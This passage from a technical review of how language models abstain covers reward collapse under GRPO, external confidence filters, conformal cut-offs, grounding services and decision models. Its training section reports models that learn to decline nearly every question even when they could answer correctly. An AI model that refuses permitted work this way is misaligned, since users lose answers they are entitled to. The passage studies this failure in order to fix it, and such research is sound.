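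The factor *a*(1 − *a*) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand attempts. A model that almost never answers rarely generates the answers that training could reinforce, even when answering would increase its reward. The anchor is meant to prevent this, but its effect shrinks by the same factor.

Besides the formula, collapse requires that answering everything loses points on average and that the questions share the part of the model that decides whether to answer. If training could adjust the model's behaviour on each question separately, the model would become more likely to answer those with a positive *m*. Because that part is shared, training on the hard questions pushes the model towards abstaining on the easy ones too. Meanwhile, the average score rises from below zero towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress.

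Che and colleagues produced this collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using trivia questions and a reply format in which the first word committed the model to answering or refusing. On 500 questions that the model could answer reliably, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, it still got 94% to 97% of them right. Removing the reward signal from the hard questions kept the median at 1.000. A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, collapsed just as fast in a single run and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

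They also found that a common training method, GRPO, can cancel the effect of the penalty's size. GRPO samples a group of replies to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If seven of eight replies abstain and one is wrong, the wrong answer ends up with a score of −2.65 whether the penalty was 1 or 100. When answers are rare, the model therefore trains as if every penalty were 1, which implies a threshold of 0.5.

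The same arithmetic applies to any group with only two kinds of outcome, so the size of the penalty matters only when a group includes right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Wu and colleagues used GRPO when they put *t* in the prompt, which may help explain why *t* had no effect on their model. Mohamadi and colleagues used a version without the division, and their model responded a little.

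Collapse does not always happen. Mohamadi and colleagues' medical model was right only about half the time, so it would have lost points by answering everything at a penalty of 2, yet it still answered 21% of the questions after 150 steps. Che and colleagues built their question mix to meet the conditions for collapse, and they haven't tested refusals that can come anywhere in a reply.

Che and colleagues propose a fix close to Wu and colleagues' main variant. During training, the model always answers and reports a confidence. Software applies the threshold only afterwards, withholding answers whose confidence is too low. The reward combines a calibration score with a bonus for correct answers. They show that the bonus should have more weight than the calibration score, because with equal weights, as in Wu and colleagues' reward, the incentive to improve disappears on questions the model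 almost never gets right. With double weight on correctness, the 7B model ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy on the kind of questions it had stopped answering under the other training. A small added component read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the test does not show that confidence stated in words would work as well.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) keeps abstention in the training of search agents, models that look things up before answering. It bases the reward for refusing on how often an earlier version of the model got the question right, and adjusts that reward when the overall refusal rate moves away from the expected level.

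### One adjustable model or several fixed ones

A business that wants a cautious mode and a forthcoming mode could build them in three ways.

| Option | What it has to train and run | Settings | Weakness in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model that reads the threshold | One model | Any number | Abstention responds weakly or not at all |
| A separate model for each mode | One model per mode | One per model | Modes can contradict each other |
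| One model that reports its confidence, plus a filter | One model and software | Any number | Withholds many correct answers at high thresholds |

Training separate models was the most reliable way to get distinct behaviour. At the size Mohamadi and colleagues used, this took little compute: 22 to 33 GPU-hours (hours of work for one graphics processor) for each medical model. Larger models would need far more, and the business would also have to host and test each model, and retrain it whenever the underlying model changed.

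On MATH, the separate models also beat a filter on a single model trained with essentially Wu and colleagues' confidence reward. At penalties up to 5, the filter trailed by at most 4.4 points per 100 problems. At a penalty of 10, the filtered model gave correct answers to 43% of all problems and wrong answers to 2.6%, compared with 63% and 2.8% for the fixed model. It therefore scored 17 points per 100 problems, while the fixed model scored 35. Part of that gap came from a badly placed cut-off, since using the looser cut-off meant for a penalty of 5 would have raised the filtered model's score to 23.

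Mohamadi and colleagues also combined their models in a cascade, which asks the most cautious model first and moves to a less cautious one after each "I don't know". The operator can control how readily the system answers by choosing where the chain stops. On MATH, the cascade added little. A chain of the penalty-10 and penalty-5 models got 82.6% right and 5.4% wrong, while the penalty-5 model alone got 81.8% right and 5.2% wrong.

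The cascades also show that the models sometimes contradict each other. When the penalty-1 model declined a MATH problem, a more cautious model answered it a quarter of the time. Random sampling explains some of this, but users who switched to a more cautious mode would sometimes get an answer that the less cautious mode had refused to give.

Two or three modes may be enough. Switching to the model trained for each penalty, instead of using the penalty-2 model for everything, gained 0.12 points per problem at a penalty of 10, 0.02 when errors had no penalty, and almost nothing in between. Users can weaken a cautious mode by asking again. When Mohamadi and colleagues gave the penalty-1 model each puzzle up to 64 times, stopping at the first answer, abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5% and errors rose from about 3% to 7%. A "regenerate" button lets users do the same, so an operator that needs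 a firm limit on errors would have to count repeated attempts as one question.

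## Experiments with thresholds applied outside the model

With an external threshold, the model always produces an answer, and software withholds it if its confidence score is below the cut-off. The model therefore can't fail to follow the setting, but the threshold works only as well as the confidence score predicts whether an answer is correct.

### Generating, scoring, recalibrating and releasing

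*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* tests such a filter on Qwen3-14B, in four steps:

1. The model answers the question, under an instruction to give its best short answer and not to abstain.
2. The software computes P(True) as 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* is the gap between the raw scores that the model gives to "True" and "False" when asked to judge its answer.
3. The software replaces *z* with α*z* + β in that formula. It chooses α and β so that the result fits 500 graded answers as closely as possible.
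4. The software releases the answer if the recalibrated probability exceeds the threshold. Otherwise the user sees "IDK".

If the fit gives α = 0.5 and β = −1, a raw score of 0.95 becomes 0.62, and 0.99 becomes 0.79. An answer needs a raw score above 0.998 to meet a threshold of 0.9.

The third step made a large difference. The researchers tested thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 on 2,000 TriviaQA questions and averaged the results. With raw scores, the software released 71.0% of the answers, and 35.7% of those were wrong, which is worse than always abstaining. With recalibrated scores, it released 20.2%, of which 23.0% were wrong, and it beat the always-abstain baseline. (RiskEval's enforced rule, which left all ten models below zero on the hardest questions, used raw stated confidence.)

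Recalibration can't make up for a score that ranks answers poorly. This P(True) score had an AUROC of 0.78, and at a threshold of 0.85 the software released only two of the 2,000 answers. Fitting the score to another 8,000 graded answers changed almost nothing.

The researchers got a better result when they used those 8,000 answers to train a modified copy of the model, called a selector, to predict whether a proposed answer is correct. This raised the AUROC to 0.85. Average coverage rose from 20.2% to 30.9%, while the error rate among the released answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. At a threshold of 0.65, the selector released about as many answers as before, but fewer of them were wrong. At 0.85, coverage rose from 0.1% to 20.9%. Training the selector three times took under two hours in total on one machine.

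On a set of 200 TriviaQA questions, the researchers compared the selector with a threshold stated in the original model's prompt.

| Threshold | Coverage, stated in prompt | Accuracy, stated in prompt | Coverage, selector | Accuracy, selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 78.0% | 55.8% | 45.7% | 83.9% |
| 0.75 | 78.0% | 55.8% | 33.5% | 89.1% |
| 0.85 | 77.0% | 55.2% | 18.8% | 92.9% |
| 0.90 | 75.5% | 57.0% | 10.3% | 98.4% |
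| 0.95 | 75.0% | 56.7% | 1.3% | 100% |

The stated threshold hardly affected the model, and its answers were never as accurate as the setting required. The selector's answers always met the required accuracy, although its figures at 0.90 and 0.95 are based on few answers. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train the model on prompts that stated a threshold. Raising that threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by only about two points, whether or not the training reward had depended on the threshold.

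The selector, still calibrated on TriviaQA, did worse on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google. It released 9.5% of the answers, 43.0% of them wrong, and scored slightly below a baseline that always abstains. At a threshold of 0.85, which implies an error rate of at most 15%, about a third of the released answers were wrong. The selector still ranked the answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79, but its probabilities were too high for the new questions. Moon's filter failed in the same way when it was applied to PopQA after TriviaQA.

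Part of the NQ-Open loss comes from grading errors. The automatic grader required an exact match with a reference answer, and a human review of 150 responses from both datasets found 40 correct answers that it had marked wrong. Correcting the grades of the reviewed answers moved the selector's NQ-Open score so close to zero that it can't be statistically distinguished from the score for always abstaining.

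### Comparing confidence scores

Zhang and colleagues compared four confidence scores on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using three sets of factual questions. The simplest score is the average log-probability of the words in the answer, which the model computes anyway. Another, P(True), takes one more call to the model.

Semantic entropy measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. The researchers drew ten more answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and computed −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each group's share of the answers. If all ten answers are 1471, the entropy is 0. If six are 1471, three are 1481 and one is 1417, it is about 0.9. The score can't detect an error that the model repeats every time.

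A probe, which reads the model's internal activations, needs graded answers for training and then adds almost no cost.

The table shows the share of withheld answers that were wrong, averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset. The same number of answers was withheld for each score.

| Score | Extra work per question | Access the operator needs | Withheld answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
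| Average log-probability | None | Word probabilities | 59.5% |
| P(True) | One scoring call | Probabilities of "true" and "false" | 74.8% |
| Semantic entropy | Ten more answers and a comparison of their meanings | Text only | 84.6% |
| Probe | Negligible after training | Internal activations | Not reported |

The probe's missing figure was probably close to that of semantic entropy, because the two filters left similar error rates among the released answers.

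Qwen2.5-7B got 39.8% of TriviaQA questions wrong when it answered all of them. According to the published figures, withholding the 27% of answers with the lowest log-probability would have reduced the error rate only to 38.3%, hardly better than withholding answers at random. Using semantic entropy instead reduced it to 22.1%. Log-probability likely did poorly in part because the model reasoned before answering. By the time it writes a date such as "1471", its reasoning has usually settled on that date, so the date gets a high probability whether or not it is right.

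The best confidence score depends on the task, so an operator has to compare scores on the product's own questions. Salem and colleagues used multiple-choice science questions and took the probability of the option the model chose as the score. With a 10% limit on errors, that score let Qwen3-4B answer 85% of the questions, while a probe let it answer only 5%.

An operator can still sample several answers from a remote service that does not expose word probabilities or activations. A selector like the one for Qwen3-14B uses only the question and the answer, so an operator could in principle train an open model to judge a closed model's answers.

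### Separating better answers from better withholding

Developers often train models to abstain because such models make fewer errors than an ordinary model with a filter. Zhang and colleagues asked whether these models choose better which questions to decline, or simply know more answers after training. They compared each one with a filter at the same coverage and split the error rate into parts:

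*r* = *r*₀/*c* − *G*ₐ − *G*_d(1 − *c*)/*c*

Here *c* is coverage, *r* is the error rate among the released answers, and *r*₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. *G*ₐ is the net number of wrong answers that training corrected, divided by the number of answers released. *G*_d is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong.

The table shows this applied to Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, per 1,000 questions. TruthRL is a reinforcement learning method that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error.

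| | TruthRL | Original model with a semantic entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers from the original model | 398 | 398 |
| Net errors corrected by training | 45 | 0 |
| Would-be errors withheld | 235 | 237 |
| Wrong answers released | 118 | 161 |
| Error rate among the 727 released answers | 16.2% | 22.1% |

The filter chose which answers to withhold as well as TruthRL did, and TruthRL's whole advantage came from giving better answers. The pattern was the same on average across all nine combinations, where 84.3% of TruthRL's abstentions and 84.6% of the filter's were on questions that the original model got wrong.

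This suggests training the model only to answer correctly and leaving abstention to a filter. Zhang and colleagues call this TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". They compared it with TruthRL, R-Tuning and UCPO. R-Tuning trains on example answers labelled "sure" or "unsure", and UCPO adjusts the reward for abstaining during training. The table gives mean error rates among the released answers, with a probe as the filter and coverage set to match each trained method.

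| Method | Its own error rate | Original model with filter | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL (three reward settings) | 27.45% | 31.37% | 25.96% |
| R-Tuning | 28.98% | 24.77% | 20.86% |
| UCPO | 31.96% | 26.14% | 22.55% |

The mean error rate with TAPS was 1.5 points lower than with TruthRL, 8.1 lower than with R-Tuning and 9.4 lower than with UCPO. Even a filter on the untrained model beat R-Tuning and UCPO. The lead over TruthRL is less secure because it comes entirely from Qwen3-8B, where the error rate with TAPS was 5 points lower. On the other two models, it was 0.3 points higher on average. Even if TAPS only matches TruthRL, it is the better choice for an adjustable product, because the operator can change coverage without retraining.

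Training for accuracy often made Llama-3.1-8B's own confidence signals worse at ranking answers. A probe refitted after training kept most of its ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, so an operator should refit the filter whenever the model changes.

The comparison tests only how well the confidence scores rank answers. The researchers set each cut-off to reach a given coverage, so the results don't show that answers scoring above 0.9 are 90% likely to be right.

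### Retraining as a control

Zhang and colleagues also tried to control TruthRL's coverage by varying its reward for abstaining. As in *I-CALM*, a reward of *r* implies a threshold of (1 + *r*)/2. They trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B with rewards of −1, −0.9, −0.75, −0.5 and 0, which imply thresholds of 0%, 5%, 12.5%, 25% and 50%.

When the reward for declining was −1, the model answered nearly everything. At −0.9, where it should decline only if its answer has less than a 5% chance of being right, coverage dropped sharply. Higher rewards made little further difference, and coverage sometimes rose when it should have fallen. In the main experiments, the implied threshold ranged from 25% to 75%, but coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. In the ninth, Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA, coverage rose from 38% to 46% as the threshold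 increased.

Mohamadi and colleagues had more success with separate models, and the training method may explain why. TruthRL uses GRPO, which includes a division that can cancel the effect of a payoff's size. Mohamadi and colleagues left out that division.

### Coarse steps

A filter can be adjusted only as finely as the confidence scores it uses allow. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still frames from short videos and 300 multiple-choice questions about them. The model stated its confidence with each answer, and software applied the cut-off.

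| Cut-off | Coverage | Error rate among the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 23.6% |
| 0.54 | 97.3% | 22.6% |
| 0.71 | 63.7% | 9.4% |
| 0.83 | 63.0% | 9.0% |
| 0.92 | 17.3% | 1.9% |

Raising the cut-off from 0.54 to 0.71 withheld 101 more answers, of which 48 were wrong. Raising it to 0.83 withheld only two more, and raising it to 0.92 withheld another 137, of which 16 were wrong. The model's stated confidence was usually a round figure such as 0.7, 0.9 or 1.0, so coverage changes abruptly when the cut-off passes one of these, and an operator who wants 40% coverage has no suitable cut-off.

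If users adjusted such a filter with a smooth slider, most movements would do nothing and a few would change the product completely. The operator could offer three or four named modes instead, or use a second score, such as word probability, to rank answers with the same stated confidence.

### Turning an error limit into a cut-off

Conformal and related methods turn an error limit, such as "at most 10% of answers wrong", into a cut-off by testing a confidence score on graded questions. The score doesn't have to be calibrated. Dong and Shinnou (2026) give a version with a simple proof in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*.

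Suppose the operator has 500 graded questions and accepts a 5% risk that the procedure picks a bad cut-off. Before looking at the grades, the operator lists five candidate cut-offs and divides the 5% risk equally among them, 1% for each. The operator then counts the errors among the answers scoring above each one and computes an upper bound, which is the highest true error rate consistent with so few errors. For the cut-off of 0.7 shown below, the bound is 9.2%, because a true error rate of 9.2% would give only a 1% chance of 16 or fewer errors in 300 answers.

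| Cut-off | Answers released | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 2 | 2.0% | 8.1% |
| 0.8 | 200 | 8 | 4.0% | 8.5% |
| 0.7 | 300 | 16 | 5.3% | 9.2% |
| 0.6 | 400 | 36 | 9.0% | 12.9% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 70 | 14.0% | 18.0% |

The lowest cut-off with an error bound under 10% is 0.7, which gives 60% coverage. The observed error rate at 0.6 is also under 10%, but that could be luck.

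A product can use the same table for every setting on a slider, because there is at least a 95% chance that all five bounds hold at once. A 15% error limit gives a cut-off of 0.6, and a 20% limit gives 0.5. For a 5% limit, the procedure returns no cut-off, so the product should tell the user that the setting is unavailable.

These bounds use the Clopper–Pearson formula, which is exact for counts of errors. Dong and Shinnou also allow Hoeffding's simpler formula, but with it none of the five cut-offs would meet a 10% limit.

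In this example, the procedure is guaranteed to have at least a 95% chance of choosing a cut-off that keeps the long-run error rate among released answers to 10% or less. The guarantee covers questions from the same source as the graded ones, with the same model, prompt, score and standard of correctness. An individual answer may still be less than 90% likely to be right, and a batch can still exceed the limit. If the true error rate is 9%, more than a quarter of batches of 100 answers will contain more than ten errors.

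The guarantee also depends on dividing the risk among the candidate cut-offs. Dong and Shinnou do this in their proof, but their published pseudocode tries every observed score as a cut-off without dividing the risk, so the proof doesn't cover it. Salem and colleagues' standard procedure also searched 100 cut-offs without dividing the risk. The observed error rate exceeded the limit in 9% to 11% of their trials, although they had aimed for 5% and the questions came from a single pool. They blame the small calibration set, but the undivided search and chance variation in the test questions probably contributed too.

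Other methods give a weaker guarantee. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) study an error rate averaged over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. An unlucky operator could still get a bad cut-off even if this average is within the target. They also construct a case in which an earlier method, which picks the most lenient cut-off that looks safe on the calibration data, has an error rate of 20.8% against a target of 20%.

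Their own method avoids this by starting from a cut-off tested on separate data and loosening it only slightly, which makes it very cautious. With a 20% error limit on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, Qwen2.5-32B answered 77.5% of the questions with 7.8% errors. Under the earlier method, it answered nearly all of them with 16.0% errors, still within the limit. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B answered only 0.4% of the questions under the cautious method, compared with 34.7% under the earlier one.

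### When the questions or the users change

The guarantee can fail even if only the mix of questions changes. Salem and colleagues calibrated for a 10% error limit using equal shares of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested on a mix in which half were hard. The error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers defined "hard" by the deployed model's own confidence, which may have affected these figures. When they used another model's confidence instead, the error rate exceeded the limit in 31% and 36% of trials, respectively. The excess was often small, since Qwen3-4B's average error rate was 9.9%.

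Asking Qwen3-4B to reason step by step did more damage. With the old cut-off, its error rate rose to 20.3%, twice the limit. A more formal wording of the prompt had almost no effect. A prompt can therefore affect an external filter by changing the scores, even though it can't change the cut-off. If users can write their own instructions, they may invalidate the operator's calibration without knowing it.

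The filter can also become too strict when the questions change. Llama-3.1-8B answered 70% of a set of science questions with a cut-off calibrated on that set, but only 29% with a cut-off calibrated on a harder set. The other two models answered none of the science questions with a cut-off calibrated on the harder set.

One group of users can get most of the errors even if nothing changes. Suppose that in the worked example, 30 of the 300 released answers went to people asking about local history, and 9 of those were wrong. Their error rate is 30%, while everyone else's is 2.6%, and the overall guarantee still holds. The operator could set a separate cut-off for each group, but certifying a 10% limit for a group at 95% confidence takes at least 29 released answers, all correct. Salem and colleagues' method does this for several groups at once and uses a broader group where data are scarce.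 It kept every group within the limit for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, but Qwen3-4B's coverage fell from 85% to 48%. Qwen3-4B's error rate was then 1.8%, well below the 10% limit, so the method withheld many correct answers.

Some changes do little harm. When Ortiz cut the number of video frames from as many as 18 to 6, coverage at a cut-off of 0.71 fell from 63.7% to 53.7%, but the error rate stayed at about 9%. Accuracy fell by only about four points, and average stated confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.80. Ortiz considers the small drop in confidence a failure because the model had a third of the evidence, but calibration requires confidence to follow accuracy. A separate test that used the probabilities of the answer options supports Ortiz's view better. When the model saw frames from only the first half of each video, its accuracy fell by five points and its average confidence by one.

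A filter can closely match a coverage target when all the questions come from one source. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used a probe that estimates, after each piece of text, the chance that the final answer will be right. The software stops the model when the estimate falls below a cut-off, which saves the computation needed to finish a bad solution. To decline 30% of questions, the operator picks the cut-off that would have stopped 30% of a held-out sample. On two sets of mathematics problems, the actual abstention rate differed from the target by less than 1.2 percentage points on average.

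This precision covers how often the system abstains but not how often it is wrong. Declining 90% of a set of olympiad problems raised accuracy from 43% to 91% for a Qwen2.5 model made for mathematics, but only from 16% to 64% for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. A user who set either model to answer one question in ten would get that answer rate, but the two models' error rates would be very different.

When the questions change, the ranking of answers often holds up better than the cut-off. A probe that Davidov and colleagues trained on school mathematics ranked olympiad solutions almost as well as one trained on olympiad problems, and the TriviaQA selector also ranked NQ-Open answers fairly well. In such cases, an operator can keep the score and recalibrate the cut-off on new graded answers. For the step-by-step prompt, recalibrating lowered Salem and colleagues' error rate from 20.3% to 6.7%, but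 coverage fell from 67% to 36%.

Calibration requires a modest amount of grading. When the researchers recalibrated Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions with a 10% limit, 25 graded examples were too few to release any answers. The model could answer 28% of the questions with 50 examples, 56% with 100, and 70% with 500. However, the grades have to be accurate. When the researchers randomly flipped 10% of the grades for Qwen3-4B, coverage fell from 85% to under 9% because the procedure counted many correct answers as errors.

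## Settings in deployed products and the rules on who may change them

Operators can already buy external filters with an adjustable cut-off. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell services that compare an assistant's answer with a source document, such as a bank's list of fees, and score how well the document supports the answer, which the industry calls grounding. Most of the filters on sale don't estimate the probability that an answer is true.

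### Cut-offs in cloud services

Amazon's service comes closest to an abstention threshold. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* explains that the service scores each answer for grounding and for relevance to the question, and that the operator sets a minimum for each score with a slider or by typing a number. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that returns a support score and cites a source for each supported sentence. In Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, the operator adjusts the detector's sensitivity by picking a domain (medical or generic) and a task (summarising or answering questions), rather than by choosing a number.

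| Service | What it measures | Scale | Default cut-off | Below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Support in the source, and relevance to the question | 0 to 0.99 | None given, but Amazon suggests starting at 0.7 for some uses | The service shows the operator's own message in place of the answer, or only reports the problem |
| Google check grounding | Roughly, the share of claims that the source supports | 0 to 1 | 0.6, for citations | The claim gets no citation, and the operator's software decides what to do |
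| Microsoft groundedness detection | Whether the source supports the text | Yes or no | No numerical cut-off | The service flags the unsupported text and can rewrite it |

(In 2024, Microsoft also documented an output giving the proportion of unsupported text, which an operator could have used for a cut-off.)

A grounding score measures whether a source supports an answer, not whether the answer is true. If a tourist leaflet wrongly dates a bridge to 1481, an assistant that repeats that date scores high, while one that gives the correct date of 1471 scores low. Filters that use this score therefore suit a bank that trusts its own list of fees, but they do little for someone who asks a general question without attaching a document.

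Google's score loosely approximates the share of claims that the source supports, so it also can't be read as a probability. In Google's example, an answer correctly names James Cameron as the director of *Titanic* but wrongly lists Brad Pitt among its stars. The answer scores 0.54 because the source supports only one of its two sentences. By the same logic, a ten-sentence answer with one invented sentence would score about 0.9. An operator who wants to catch that sentence can turn on separate scores for each claim.

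Amazon scores answers in two ways, called Classic and Standard. Classic marks an answer down for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences, so the same answer can score differently under Standard, and the same cut-off of 0.7 can let different answers through. If an operator who uses Standard later updates the filter without specifying Standard again, the filter goes back to Classic, although the cut-off still reads 0.7. The filter can also fail when the assistant displays its answer as it writes, because the user may read an irrelevant reply before the service marks it as irrelevant.

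AWS advises operators to set the cut-off according to how much inaccuracy they can tolerate, and gives customer-facing finance as an example where it should be high. This advice is sensible, but the formula that converts how serious an error is into a threshold doesn't work with these scores, because a grounding score of 0.9 doesn't mean that an answer is 90% likely to be right. An operator who needs that likelihood would have to grade a sample of answers to find out which score corresponds to it.

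Microsoft's rewriting feature can correct an answer instead of withholding it. If an answer dates the Battle of Hastings to 1065 and the source gives 1066, the service can correct the date. The accuracy of the corrected answer depends on the source.

Customer-service bots often have a fallback with no numeric confidence threshold. BMC's documentation describes a chatbot that checks each message against a tree of conditions and moves to a "Do not understand" reply if nothing matches. This fallback can't catch a wrong answer to a request that the bot recognises. In 2024, IBM published a sample prompt that told the model to answer customers from a help article and to say "I don't know" if the article had no good answer, leaving the model to judge what counted as good.

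### What users of chat assistants can adjust

The main chat assistants don't appear to let users set a numerical abstention threshold. Users can often choose how long the model reasons, turn on web search, or write custom instructions that apply to every conversation. Reasoning and search mainly change how often the model is right, which shifts the whole risk-coverage curve. Custom instructions can move the assistant along the curve, though not by a predictable amount.

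More reasoning may improve a model's answers without improving its decisions about when to abstain. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, October 2026), a legal study, cites tests on twenty datasets in which training models to reason sometimes made them worse at abstaining. It also cites a finding that reasoning models used more computation on wrong answers than on right ones in legal analysis, so a long wait does not indicate a reliable answer. A change in reasoning can also upset the calibration of an operator's external filter, as it did for Salem and colleagues.

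Search probably reduces errors, but many remain. Demir reports that commercial legal research tools, which look up documents before answering, hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. In another study, general-purpose models hallucinated at least 58% of the time. The studies used different questions, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much search helps.

Of these settings, only custom instructions let a user ask directly for abstention. The *I-CALM* results suggest that the effect of asking will vary widely between models. A request for brevity can also undo a request for caution, as it did in Moon's trained model, and many users probably ask for both.

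### Models that return a probability

On September 15, 2026, the start-up TypeSafe AI released a new kind of product for operators called Jev, a model that writes no text. The developer supplies some information and a question with a fixed set of possible answers, and Jev returns a number for each answer that is meant to be its probability. *The Dark Side of Jev* (AI Agents Simplified and Esfandiar, 2026) describes three kinds of question: yes or no, a choice among up to 255 options, and a score within a range. Jev reads its input as an ordinary language model does but skips the slow step of writing a reply word by word. In one researcher's tests, it took about as long to choose among 200 options as between two. TypeSafe trains Jev to match its probabilities to outcomes but has not published the design.

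OpenAI soon offered a similar service for developers, the Decisions API, which is built on the GPT-6 Luna model and became generally available on October 22, 2026. When Willison (2026), in *Release*, gave it a photograph of two pelicans and asked whether the image contained any mammals, it returned a probability of 0.0. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the document-storage company Box uses the service to sort business documents and sends the lower-confidence cases to human reviewers. This is an external threshold, and the operator chooses the cut-off.

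These models can check an answer to an open question but can't write one. An operator could give such a model the proposed date of 1471 and a page from the town archive, and ask for the probability that the page supports the date.

Demir tested how well such checks work in law, where lawyers have faced sanctions for citing cases that don't exist or don't support their arguments. The study used the 5,314 test items from CaseHOLD, a collection of excerpts from US court opinions. Each excerpt cites an earlier case, and the model has to pick that case's holding (what the court decided) from five options. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and made it the correct answer in 1,670 items by replacing the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

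In a pilot with 1,000 items, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The model chose a holding in 60% of the items that had no correct one, with an average stated confidence of 91%. An average that high means that at least 64% of these wrong choices had a stated confidence of 75% or more, so an operator who trusted the figures and set a cut-off of 75% would have released them. Raising the cut-off to 90% reduced wrong choices to about the same level as using a decision model as a filter, but an operator would need labelled data (items whose correct answers are already known) to find that out.

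Demir's main study compared four decision models, which return probabilities as Jev does, with six ordinary language models that returned only an answer. The table shows results for all four decision models and two of the ordinary language models. The column for all wrong holdings, calculated from the published figures, also counts items where the correct holding was available but the model picked another.

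| Model | Type | Picked a holding when none was correct | Chose "none" when a holding was correct | All wrong holdings, share of all items | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision model | 30% | 26% | 18% | $0.035 |
| d1-ultra (Liquid AI) | Decision model | 41% | 10% | 20% | $0.021 |
| pplx-decider (Perplexity) | Decision model | 57% | 2% | 26% | $0.012 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision model | 61% | 10% | 35% | $0.058 |
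| GPT-6 Luna | Language model | 67% | 3% | 36% | $0.077 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Language model | 38% | 4% | 19% | $0.659 |

Jev was the most cautious model, but it cited a wrong holding about as often overall as Gemini did, and it declined a quarter of the items it could have answered. Its advantages over Gemini are that it costs about a nineteenth as much and is adjustable.

An operator can trade missed unanswerable items against wrongly declined answerable ones by changing the probability of "none" at which a decision model abstains. Without this adjustment, pplx-decider recognised 43.5% of the items with no correct holding. A cut-off that made it abstain more readily raised this to 57.7%, while the share of answerable items it wrongly declined rose only from 1.8% to 4.2%. Gemini recognised slightly more, 62.2%, at the same rate of wrongly declined items, but it offers only that one operating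 point.

One of Demir's methods accepts Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider independently picks the same option, and otherwise sends the item to a person. It needs no cut-off, so a firm with no labelled data could use it from the first day. The method cut wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4% of items and raised unnecessary reviews from 3.0% to 12.7%. That trade is worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review, and nearly every lawyer must think it is.

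The study covers one task, with a missing answer that Demir constructed and with the language models' reasoning kept low. Demir also cites work in which Jev's confidence stayed high without relevant information and decision models' calibration shifted with the wording of the question, so operators who buy probability estimates still have to check them.

### The developers' published rules

OpenAI's Model Spec treats uncertainty as a matter of honesty and sets no confidence threshold for answering. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their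 applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

In the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, "Express uncertainty" was a guideline, the lowest level of authority, while the rules against lying and factual errors stood one level higher (Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). OpenAI said at the time that users and developers could override most of the guidelines, so either could have told the model to stop hedging or to hedge more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar in philosophy and practice, so this flexibility has probably survived. OpenAI has also removed most of its detailed rules on style and given users' preferences more weight (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

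*Claude's Constitution* asks Anthropic's models to acknowledge uncertainty and convey neither more nor less confidence than they have. Anthropic sets the outer limits, operators can adjust the defaults within them, and users can adjust what operators leave open. Operators can restrict what Claude does for users, but Claude should still tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere. Claude should also be warier of requests to loosen its behaviour than of requests to be more careful.

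These rules separate the decision to answer from how the model presents the answer. The honesty rules don't forbid an operator from having Claude answer at 60% confidence, but an instruction to present a 60% guess as certain would break them. At a low threshold, Claude could give the quiz player the bridge date, but it should indicate its doubt.

If an operator demands an answer every time and a user asks for answers only when the model is sure, OpenAI's order of authority favours the operator. If the operator has given no instruction on the matter, the model should follow the user's request. Many operators probably never mention a confidence threshold, so users may have more say in practice than the ranking suggests.

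All this describes intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick).

### Who pays for a wrong answer

Who should control the setting depends largely on who pays for the errors. Suppose a travel company's assistant answers questions about visa rules. A correct answer is worth $10 to the customer. A wrong one costs the customer $90 and costs the company $10 to handle the complaint. If the assistant abstains, the customer phones the call centre, which costs the company $8.

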